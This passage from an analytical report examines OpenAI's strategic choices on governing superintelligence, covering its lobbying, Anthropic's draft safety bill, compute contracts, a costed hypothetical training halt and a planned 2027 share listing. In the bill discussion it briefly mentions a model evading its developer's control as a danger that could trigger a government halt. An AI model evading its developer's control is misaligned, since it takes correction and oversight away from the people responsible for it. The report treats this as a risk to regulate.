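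OpenAI's post proposes no penalty for breaking the limits, and that is harder to fix. A lab that expected to reach superintelligence first would have little reason to fear embarrassment, or even expulsion from an industry body. If it ignored the limits and succeeded, the result would be the single-company option instead of competition under shared standards. Governments could prevent this by making the limits law, and Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt training in some circumstances.

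### A step towards an agency, or a substitute for one?

An international agency would need an agreed measure of capability, a system for reporting incidents, and inspectors familiar with frontier labs. The Standards Authority and the embedded assessors could have all three in place years before governments agreed on a treaty. So the second way of backing neither is compatible with the agency option and might make it easier.

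The nuclear industry offers some support for this view. In 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. This national scheme led to a similar international one in 1989, when operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators after the Chernobyl disaster, with both Soviet and American members.

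But the world association is still made up of operators and cannot close a plant. The American institute has had more influence partly because its members also face the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close plants. The Standards Authority would not have the backing of such a regulator. Ten years is also far too long if Altman and Pachocki are roughly right about how soon AI will do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.

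Voluntary standards could make an agency less likely by giving governments a reason to do nothing more. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety the same week he announced the accord with the six companies, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. He might have rejected them without the accord, but a president who dislikes global rules can now point to an American arrangement. If the Authority works fairly well, Congress will also feel less pressure to act.

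This course looks more like a substitute for an international agency than a step toward one, although OpenAI may not intend it that way. Nothing in the published plans would bring in Chinese labs or pass the Authority's work to a public body. OpenAI could change this before the Authority launches by asking for a charter clause that opens membership to foreign labs on the same terms, and another that hands over the Authority's tests and incident records to an international agency if governments create one. Neither clause would slow OpenAI down today, so if it did not ask for them, its support for an agency would be harder to believe.

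## How would each choice change OpenAI's lobbying?

Backing an agency would change OpenAI's lobbying the most. The company would have to ask Washington for a treaty that the Trump administration opposes, and for inspectors with legal powers over its own labs. If it backed a merger, it would have to ask for a much broader exemption from competition law than the one AI companies have already sought. If OpenAI backed neither, its lobbyists could carry on roughly as they do now.

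### OpenAI's lobbying budget

OpenAI's federal lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. It spent nearly $3 million in 2025, almost 70% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Meta spent $26.29 million that year, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $1.2 million for the second quarter, OpenAI's highest quarterly total at that point. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI in both quarters.

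OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

Companies must also disclose what they lobbied about and whom they contacted. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), its filing for the last quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 in expenses and four lobbyists. They contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. The filing describes the subjects in broad terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "copyright", and mentions no bill or treaty. It also doesn't list the State Department, which would normally help negotiate a treaty. The missing bill numbers are weak evidence of what the lobbyists discussed, because the law requires them only as far as practicable.

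### Who gives to campaigns

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said it had itself never donated to a super PAC or a candidate and had no employee-funded PAC. It promised to be open about any change.

OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, according to a WIRED report quoted on the website Ftrain. The two gifts total nearly ten times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying between January 2025 and June 2026. Brockman later dropped his plan for a second gift to Leading the Future.

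OpenAI says that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objects that this leaves out Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who advised on setting the group up. OpenAI's statement may be literally true, since Lehane could have given that advice without the company controlling the group later. But Lehane runs OpenAI's lobbying and helped create a group that campaigns against stricter regulation, so members of Congress can reasonably ask whether OpenAI's lobbying or the group's campaigning reflects the company's views.

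Some OpenAI employees have given to the other side. Inc. (2026), citing an analysis of election records, reported that donors who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates for Congress, Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Each had sponsored AI legislation in his own state. Their donations are small compared with the nearly $76 million Leading the Future had raised, which was about a hundred times what the rival Guardrails Alliance had received by the end of June.

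### What OpenAI has asked for

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI once supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. In April 2026 the campaign group Tech Oversight listed OpenAI among the companies still pushing for "blanket AI preemption", a federal law that would override the states' AI laws. Lehane has argued more mildly that state laws can lead to a national standard. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants Congress to copy the states' rules and then stop the states from adding more. OpenAI's June statement supports "rigorous testing" and "strong safety standards" but does not mention preemption.

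Altman also has a foreign policy argument, which he calls "democratic AI". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, traces its fullest version to Altman's 2024 Washington Post article. He argued there that either the United States and its allies will build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to extend their power. The argument is convenient for a company that wants more data centres and few delays, because it makes anything that slows OpenAI appear to help China.

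In July 2026 OpenAI took two positions that brought it closer to Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, both also officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which supports an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI.

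### Anthropic's draft bill

Two proposals from Anthropic will force OpenAI to be more specific. The first is a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in private, until Politico obtained a copy in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each frontier lab and its models. The labs may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the results. 龙 adds that each lab would need at least two evaluations a year.
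2. If the evaluators find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing.
3. The government can then block the model, but only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

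Accounts differ on what the government could block. 龙 writes that the Commerce Department could halt a model's training or use. Bot Mutiny says release or use, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) mentions only release. Bot Mutiny is probably the most reliable on this because it follows Politico, which had the text. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says a judge in Washington, DC, would order the halt, so the department might have to go to court first.

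If the bill does not cover training, a lab could finish building a dangerous model before anyone had the power to stop it. "Use" might include a lab's own use of a model for AI research, but faster research is not one of the three dangers on the list. So the bill would do little about recursive self-improvement unless a model was also about to escape or cause an attack.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Their complaint is easier to understand given that the government had already restricted models without such a law. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and OpenAI's latest release also met government delays, according to Axios. Anthropic's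 bill might replace these improvised powers with a narrower one, and it would override some state laws. It would make regulation more predictable for the labs, which is a reason for OpenAI to like it.

OpenAI is not known to have endorsed or opposed the bill. Supporting it would fit Lehane's argument about the states, since the draft borrows language from California's AI laws. But it would also mean accepting the government's power to block a model, which OpenAI's own plan for federal rules avoids.

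### Amodei's November plan

In the second proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei went further, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is much shorter.

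Altman backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. He also wrote that month that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing was different from stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He is not known to have endorsed the November legislation. In its 30 November statement, OpenAI set out a similar aim but did not say who would enforce it.

The waiting period would test OpenAI most. A legal wait would also apply to Anthropic and Google, so OpenAI would not lose ground to them by obeying it. It could still lose ground to Chinese labs, and Altman could use his existing "democratic AI" argument to object.

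### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. He had criticised the labs' warnings about open-weight models on similar grounds in July. 龙 reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang make the same objection to rules like those in Anthropic's bill, saying they would burden new developers too heavily.

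They have a point about motives. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so restrictions on open models would probably bring both companies customers. Letting labs pay their own evaluators also creates the conflict of interest that rating agencies had before 2008.

The claim about new developers depends on which developers the rules cover. California's 2025 law puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Congress used the same test, the companies affected could easily afford two evaluations a year. The critics also have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta would have to obey the rules.

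Sacks's and the safety advocates' complaints could both be right, because a law could be too weak to stop a dangerous model from OpenAI and still expensive enough to discourage a newcomer. OpenAI could answer both by supporting rules that cost large labs the most, with government-assigned evaluators and fees that rise with revenue.

### If OpenAI backed an agency

OpenAI would need to lobby for American membership of the agency, which would normally require a treaty approved by two-thirds of the senators present. It would also need a domestic law that lets inspectors into private labs and makes their findings binding. The company would have to press the White House to negotiate with China too, so the State Department and the National Security Council would matter as much to its lobbying as the Commerce Department does now.

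Industry has lobbied for something similar before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, yet the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers campaigned for it. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997, 74 to 26. The treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave the companies a commercial reason to support it. Altman's July proposal to reserve AI technology for countries that follow the rules could work the same way. But President Clinton supported the treaty, whereas Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

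OpenAI would have to give up its preference for a federal evaluator that cannot block a model. It could keep asking Congress to override state laws, but only in exchange for strong federal ones. It would also have to soften its "democratic AI" argument. Altman could still say that democracies should lead, but he could not argue that every delay helps China while asking China to accept the same delays.

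OpenAI would gain allies among safety researchers and its own staff, and probably some at Anthropic. The alliance with Anthropic could be uneasy because Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, and China might demand looser ones as a condition of joining. OpenAI would also oppose Sacks, Meta, Nvidia and the donors behind Leading the Future.

### If OpenAI backed a merger

Part of this campaign has already begun, and it has gone badly. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. OpenAI itself is known only to have asked Congress what the law allows, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*.

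Some senators were more receptive and tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether companies that want exemptions sincerely want safety regulation (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

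Plaintiffs in a lawsuit claim that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow down, and that this made AI subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which US law generally protects.

All this opposition was to a slowdown, after which the labs would still have been competitors. An exemption for a full merger would be permanent and would end that competition. Congress would probably want a lot in return, such as public seats on the board or limits on the merged company's prices. A joint research institution would need less from Congress.

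To lobby for a merger bill, OpenAI would have to abandon its argument against concentrated power, at least in its current form. OpenAI said in a June statement that AI's future should not be shaped by "any one company or organization", and the bill's opponents would certainly quote it. Start-ups and open-model developers would also oppose the bill. OpenAI's new allies would be Anthropic and Google, if they agreed to merge, and perhaps officials who would rather guard one laboratory than several.

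### If OpenAI backed neither

OpenAI would keep asking for federal testing, defend voluntary standards and try to keep binding rules light. Overriding state laws would become more important, because California could otherwise impose stricter rules than the federal government. Trump would probably help, since in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. However, only Congress can pass the broad preemption the companies want.

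OpenAI would have to drop Altman's support for an international body that can slow AI down. It could do this without an announcement, by never asking its lobbyists to work on the idea. This would not contradict its endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier*, since the letter calls only for tools.

This course would please the White House and the investors behind Leading the Future, but OpenAI would lose the trust of safety advocates and of employees who want binding rules. It could keep some of that trust by endorsing a stronger version of Anthropic's bill, which would be compatible with national regulation. If it rejected even that bill, it would rely entirely on promises that labs can withdraw.

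### Signs of which path OpenAI is following

Speeches will not show much, because Altman has praised an international agency for years without any visible lobbying for one. More useful evidence would come from what OpenAI pays for:

- **A treaty in a lobbying report.** A filing that named a treaty, or listed the State Department for the first time, would be the clearest sign of the agency option. Federal reports do not cover meetings with foreign governments, so some of the work could stay out of sight.
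- **The bill it endorses.** Support for a power to halt training would point towards the agency option. Support for preemption with no such power would suggest that OpenAI had chosen neither.
- **The wording of an antitrust exemption.** The subject alone proves little. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, found the labs already discussing it in the third quarter of 2026, and they would need some protection even to agree on shared limits. A request that covered mergers or joint ownership would be different.
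- **New staff.** OpenAI had four registered lobbyists at the end of 2025. Hiring people who have negotiated arms control agreements would suggest an agency, while hiring merger lawyers would be ambiguous, since any large company needs them.
- **Donations.** A company gift to a super PAC would be a change of policy, and the choice of super PAC would show whether OpenAI wanted stricter rules or lighter ones. Gifts from Brockman or other employees say less about the company.

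Companies file their lobbying reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report for July to September 2027 is due on 20 October, just after Altman's one-year deadline.

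## How would each choice affect OpenAI's partnerships?

OpenAI can change its lobbying positions on its own, but it needs its partners' consent to change its contracts. An agency would create the largest financial risk, because OpenAI might have to keep paying for chips it could no longer use for training. A merger would require the most consents, and several of OpenAI's backers also own part of Anthropic. If OpenAI backed neither, it would need no new terms, and the existing ones reward it for growing. Most of the contracts are private, so much of this is inferred from the terms the companies have announced.

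### Microsoft

In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft reported a stake of about 25% in OpenAI, slightly less than after the reorganisation, and $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, including its share of OpenAI's sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the next three months, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* attributes most of Microsoft's AI business to OpenAI. Anything that stopped OpenAI buying computing power would therefore hurt Microsoft too.

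The companies' main published terms come from an agreement of October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) summarised, and an amendment of 27 April 2026, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced in almost identical words:

- **Models and products.** Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's technology through 2032. The licence was exclusive until April. Under the 2025 terms it also covers models built after OpenAI reaches AGI.
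- **Research methods.** The 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential methods until 2030, or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, if that came sooner.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.
- **Cloud services.** OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, but they launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy an extra $250 billion of Azure services.

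AGI used to matter much more in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel had to verify the claim. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The April amendment ended the exclusivity immediately and made the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concludes that the AGI clause is gone. That is true of the revenue payments, but neither company mentioned the research rights in April, and those may still end when the panel verifies AGI.

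Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The 2025 terms limited how much computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI, but the limits were well above what the leading models of the time needed. In its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft said it was selling its own MAI models to business customers, and *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported more MAI models in November. Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, and *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (Axios, 2026) reported that this stake added $3.2 billion to Microsoft's results in one quarter.

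### Computing suppliers and investors

OpenAI has promised to buy computing power from many companies besides Microsoft. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out AI data centres, put its three contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. Ludlow (2025), in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*, reported that payments under one of them run through 2029. The chip company Cerebras agreed to supply 750 megawatts of capacity, measured by the electricity its machines draw. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) valued the deal at more than $10 billion in January. Three months later, coverage of Cerebras's share-sale filing gave a figure above $20 billion, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

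| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to buy | Published length |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An extra $250 billion of cloud services | None given |
| Oracle | More than $300 billion of data-centre capacity | About five years |
| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud services, later raised by $100 billion | Eight years for the increase |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion of cloud services | Through 2029 for $4 billion of it |
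| Cerebras | More than $20 billion of computing | Through 2028, with options to 2030 |
| AMD | Chips drawing 6 gigawatts | Deliveries due from late 2026 |

The five amounts add up to about $730 billion. Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion in November 2025, but by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. These totals cover different periods, so they needn't conflict. Still, a company that can revise its plans by hundreds of billions of dollars probably isn't firmly committed to all the spending reported in headlines. The $250 billion for Azure still seems to be in place after the April amendment, since 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) listed it in October.

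Some of the suppliers are also investors. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Nvidia and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to invest $30 billion each in the same round in February 2026. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion, but it never became a binding contract.

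### Government customers

OpenAI's government work brings in relatively little money. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave it a one-year contract worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of what Microsoft took in from OpenAI in its last financial year. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models on classified networks. It said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or directing autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would run the models in the cloud and keep control of their safeguards.

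Under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI could supply its models to US national security customers through any cloud from October 2025, six months before it could do so for everyone else.

OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement with the British government in July 2025 to explore using AI in public services. Its plans in the United Arab Emirates are much larger. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners, including Oracle and the Emirati company G42, announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The chips for such a site need American export licences, so the American and Emirati governments both have influence over the project.

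### Would a halt excuse OpenAI from paying?

A halt ordered by a government or an agency would probably not release OpenAI from its obligations to its partners, unless its contracts specifically provide for one. Neither the 2025 summary of the Microsoft agreement nor the April announcements mention such a halt. The revenue payments would continue, but they are a percentage of OpenAI's sales, so they would shrink if sales fell.

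CoreWeave has told its investors that customers with long contracts generally have to "take or pay", meaning they owe the money whether or not they use the machines. It has also filed a redacted copy of the *Master Services Agreement* it signed with OpenAI. If that agreement is take-or-pay, OpenAI would owe as much for idle chips as for chips in use.

Large contracts usually have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an outside event such as a war or a government order prevents it from doing what it promised. But many do not excuse a party from paying, and American courts tend to read them narrowly. In 2021 a federal court in New York held that the clothing chain Gap still owed rent on a Manhattan store that government orders had closed during the pandemic. OpenAI's position could be weaker than Gap's, because an order to stop training would still let it use the same chips to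 answer customers' questions.

Lobbying for an agency could further weaken OpenAI's case for being excused from its computing contracts during a halt. Courts are less willing to excuse a party from a risk it could have foreseen, and OpenAI could hardly call a halt unforeseeable after asking governments to give an agency the power to order one. If OpenAI chooses the agency option, it should include a clause covering halts in every computing contract it signs from then on.

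### A six-month halt in figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose OpenAI owes its suppliers a fixed $40 billion a year, of which 60% pays for training and 40% for serving customers. An agency then stops all its training for six months. The bill for those months is $20 billion, of which $12 billion is for training:

| Contract | Paid during the halt | Paid for idle chips | Added later |
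|---|---|---|---|
| No suspension clause | $20 billion | $12 billion | $0 |
| Clause cancels payment for halted capacity | $8 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Clause postpones payment and extends the contract by six months | $8 billion | $0 | $12 billion |

Without a clause, OpenAI could reduce the waste by moving idle chips to other work. Finding a use for a third of them would cut the waste from $12 billion to $8 billion. Postponement would help less than it seems, because OpenAI would still pay the $12 billion years later, for chips that were out of date by then.

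A supplier would charge for a clause that cancelled payment in a worldwide halt. If it thought a halt had a 5% chance of happening in any year and would cost it $12 billion, its expected loss would be $600 million a year. That is 1.5% of the annual bill, which OpenAI could afford. But the supplier might ask for much more, because a halt would hit all its AI customers at once and it couldn't spread the risk.

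Suppliers also have debts. Boardroom Alpha reproduces part of a CoreWeave loan agreement that refers to the OpenAI contract by name. The lenders are presumably counting on OpenAI's payments, so CoreWeave may need their permission to waive any of them.

A third company could take on some of the risk. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a deal that requires Nvidia, through 2032, to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use. It is unclear whether the deal would cover chips left idle by an official order. Its $6.3 billion value is also less than a third of the value of OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave alone. Governments might have to insure the rest if they wanted labs to obey a halt without bankrupting their suppliers.

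### Inspectors in other companies' buildings

OpenAI doesn't own most of the data centers where its models run, so it couldn't let inspectors into them. At a large site it uses in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle leases them and runs the computers, and OpenAI uses the computing capacity. A promise from OpenAI to accept inspections wouldn't bind Crusoe or Oracle.

An AI law could let officials obtain a search warrant if a data centre's owner refused to let inspectors in. Congress created a similar power for international inspections of chemical plants when the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The AI law would also have to protect other customers who use the building. That may be manageable at CoreWeave, because its agreement with OpenAI is for "bare metal", meaning OpenAI rents whole machines instead of sharing them.

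The agency would have to cover Microsoft as well. The 2025 terms give Microsoft rights to the weights of OpenAI's models and allow it to pursue AGI on its own. If the agency halted only OpenAI, Microsoft might be able to keep developing the same models in its own data centres. The published terms don't show that Microsoft would do so, or that OpenAI could prevent it.

Defence work would be harder to open to inspectors. The United States let the IAEA into more of its civilian nuclear sites under an agreement that took effect in 2009, but kept the right to exclude anything of direct national security significance. It would almost certainly demand a similar exclusion for AI. An exclusion that covered only military use might be tolerable. The Pentagon uses models that OpenAI has already trained, so inspectors could examine the training without seeing any military queries. But if the exclusion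 also covered models trained for the military, the United States or China could move its most dangerous work out of inspectors' reach.

OpenAI would then have to choose between its customers. It could decline to train special models for the Pentagon, and might lose some influence in Washington but little revenue. Or it could train them outside the agency's oversight, which would give other countries a reason to hide some of their own work.

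### Merging with a rival's backers

Microsoft's 25% stake gives it a large share of the vote on a merger, but not enough to block one alone if a simple majority decides. The announced terms give Microsoft no veto, though large investors often negotiate one privately. Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank might also do so.

Several of those investors would be on both sides of a merger with Anthropic. Google and Amazon had each put billions of dollars into Anthropic before Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. An investor that owns part of both labs has less reason to care which one gets the better price, so these overlapping investments could make a deal easier. Google, however, would have to contribute its own AI lab and would want control in return.

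The April amendment removed one large obstacle by ending the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence. Google or Amazon can now receive the same rights to OpenAI's models without Microsoft's agreement. But Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 and would presumably argue that the licence covers any merged model built on OpenAI's technology. Google is unlikely to contribute its best methods if Microsoft can then use the result. The rule that OpenAI's products launch first on Azure would also be awkward for a company part-owned by the other two big cloud providers.

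In Altman's version of the merger, new models would go only to cooperating countries. The licence would also weaken that rule, because if Microsoft could sell the models itself, the merged institution would need Microsoft's consent to refuse a country.

Microsoft has shown that it will renegotiate. It objected to OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft, and the amendment followed two months later. That dispute was over which clouds could sell OpenAI's products. Microsoft would want much more in return for giving up rights to a model that combined the work of three labs.

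Who had to pay the computing bills would depend on how the deal was structured. The customer in CoreWeave's contract is OpenAI OpCo, a subsidiary. If a new parent company bought OpenAI and left that subsidiary in place, the contract would probably continue. In a 2013 case involving the drug company Roche, a Delaware court held that a merger of this kind did not transfer the acquired company's contracts to anyone else. A change-of-control clause could still let a supplier object.

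A joint research institution would be more complicated. OpenAI would have to either transfer part of its computing contracts to the institution, which normally requires the supplier's consent, or keep paying for the capacity and lend it to the institution. If it transferred a contract, CoreWeave or Oracle would want to know that the institution could pay, and might insist that OpenAI guarantee the debt.

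The combined bills could also undermine the purpose of merging. Each lab reserved enough computing power to race the others, so the merged institution would start with far more than one cautious developer needs. It could rent out the surplus, but its managers would have a strong financial reason to use it for training.

### How fixed payments reward growth

If OpenAI backed neither an agency nor a merger, it could keep its current contracts, which favour speed. Once it has reserved a chip for five years, using the chip costs little more than leaving it idle. With the hypothetical $40 billion bill, annual revenue of $50 billion would leave $10 billion for everything else. A 20% rise in revenue would double that amount, and a 20% fall would reduce it to zero.

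Some deals also give OpenAI a financial incentive to buy more. AMD granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend on OpenAI's purchases and AMD's share price. Machine Herald reports a similar arrangement with Cerebras, under which OpenAI can receive 33.4 million shares if it buys 2 gigawatts of capacity, well over twice what it has firmly ordered. The cap on Microsoft's revenue share creates a similar incentive to grow, on a larger scale, because OpenAI keeps all the revenue from sales it makes after reaching the cap.

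None of these terms forbids a slowdown, and OpenAI announced no dispute with a supplier over its September pause. But a six-month pause would be much harder to justify to partners who had built data centres expecting growth. Even if OpenAI's directors put safety first, they might already have committed the money.

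## What would each choice mean for a 2027 share listing?

If OpenAI chose a path before selling shares to the public, buyers could allow for the choice in the price they paid. If it listed first, they would have to buy without knowing which path it would take. An agency would be the hardest choice to justify to investors because it could stop OpenAI from releasing the models its growth depends on. A merger might make the listing unnecessary. Backing neither would be the easiest to explain, but OpenAI would still be in the race, and its public shareholders would want it to win.

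### The plan so far

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document a company needs before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, added that Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13% on the news.

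In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Friar called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility on timing.

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on 11 September. He said that, with everything happening in AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 4 November, Brockman told a conference that he believed the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

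Altman said only that OpenAI would list when the business was ready and the moment was right for society, and that it felt no pressure to hurry. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, noted that the company had published no target date and that the IPO might come in 2027 "or later". So 2027 is an expectation, and OpenAI could miss it without breaking a public promise.

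The safety reason for the delay is plausible, but the reasons reported earlier, in June, were the price and the uneven start of SpaceX's shares, which jumped after its IPO and then tumbled. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, so ruling out 2026 was probably a small sacrifice. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether AI companies find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than their present problems.

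### OpenAI's finances

Those problems have grown since. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes this partly to the poor reception of the company's latest model. Business sales are doing better, doubling their annual pace in the third quarter.

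Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. It had more than $130 billion at the end of September, as 박 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. At this year's pace, that would last a little under three years. But its computing commitments run to the end of the decade and are several times larger than that sum, so it will need much more revenue or outside funding.

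Investors have become harder to persuade. They last agreed to value OpenAI at $852 billion. In early November, the company was discussing a $30 billion round that could have valued it above $1.4 trillion. A month later it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). That valuation is still above the $1 trillion Altman reportedly wanted in June, so if the round closes, price will be a weaker reason to delay the listing.

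Outsiders should treat the $50 billion carefully because, as Landymore explains, OpenAI combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. An S-1 would have to show revenue under standard accounting rules.

### What the securities rules require

An S-1 must contain audited accounts and describe the company's business, owners, main risks, most important contracts and plans for the money it raises. Management must also discuss any known trend or uncertainty that is reasonably likely to affect the company's results.

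The form doesn't ask about plans for superintelligence. Whether OpenAI must mention Altman's three paths depends on their being material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that, for events that may never happen, courts should weigh both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. An international agency with real powers may be unlikely soon, but it would affect OpenAI so much that leaving the possibility out of the form would be risky.

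Buyers can sue over an S-1 that omits a material fact the rules require, and the company has almost no defence even if the omission was an honest mistake. US law gives listed companies some protection when their forecasts prove wrong, but that protection does not cover forecasts made in an IPO. OpenAI's lawyers would probably discourage Altman from including any prediction in the S-1 of when superintelligence will arrive.

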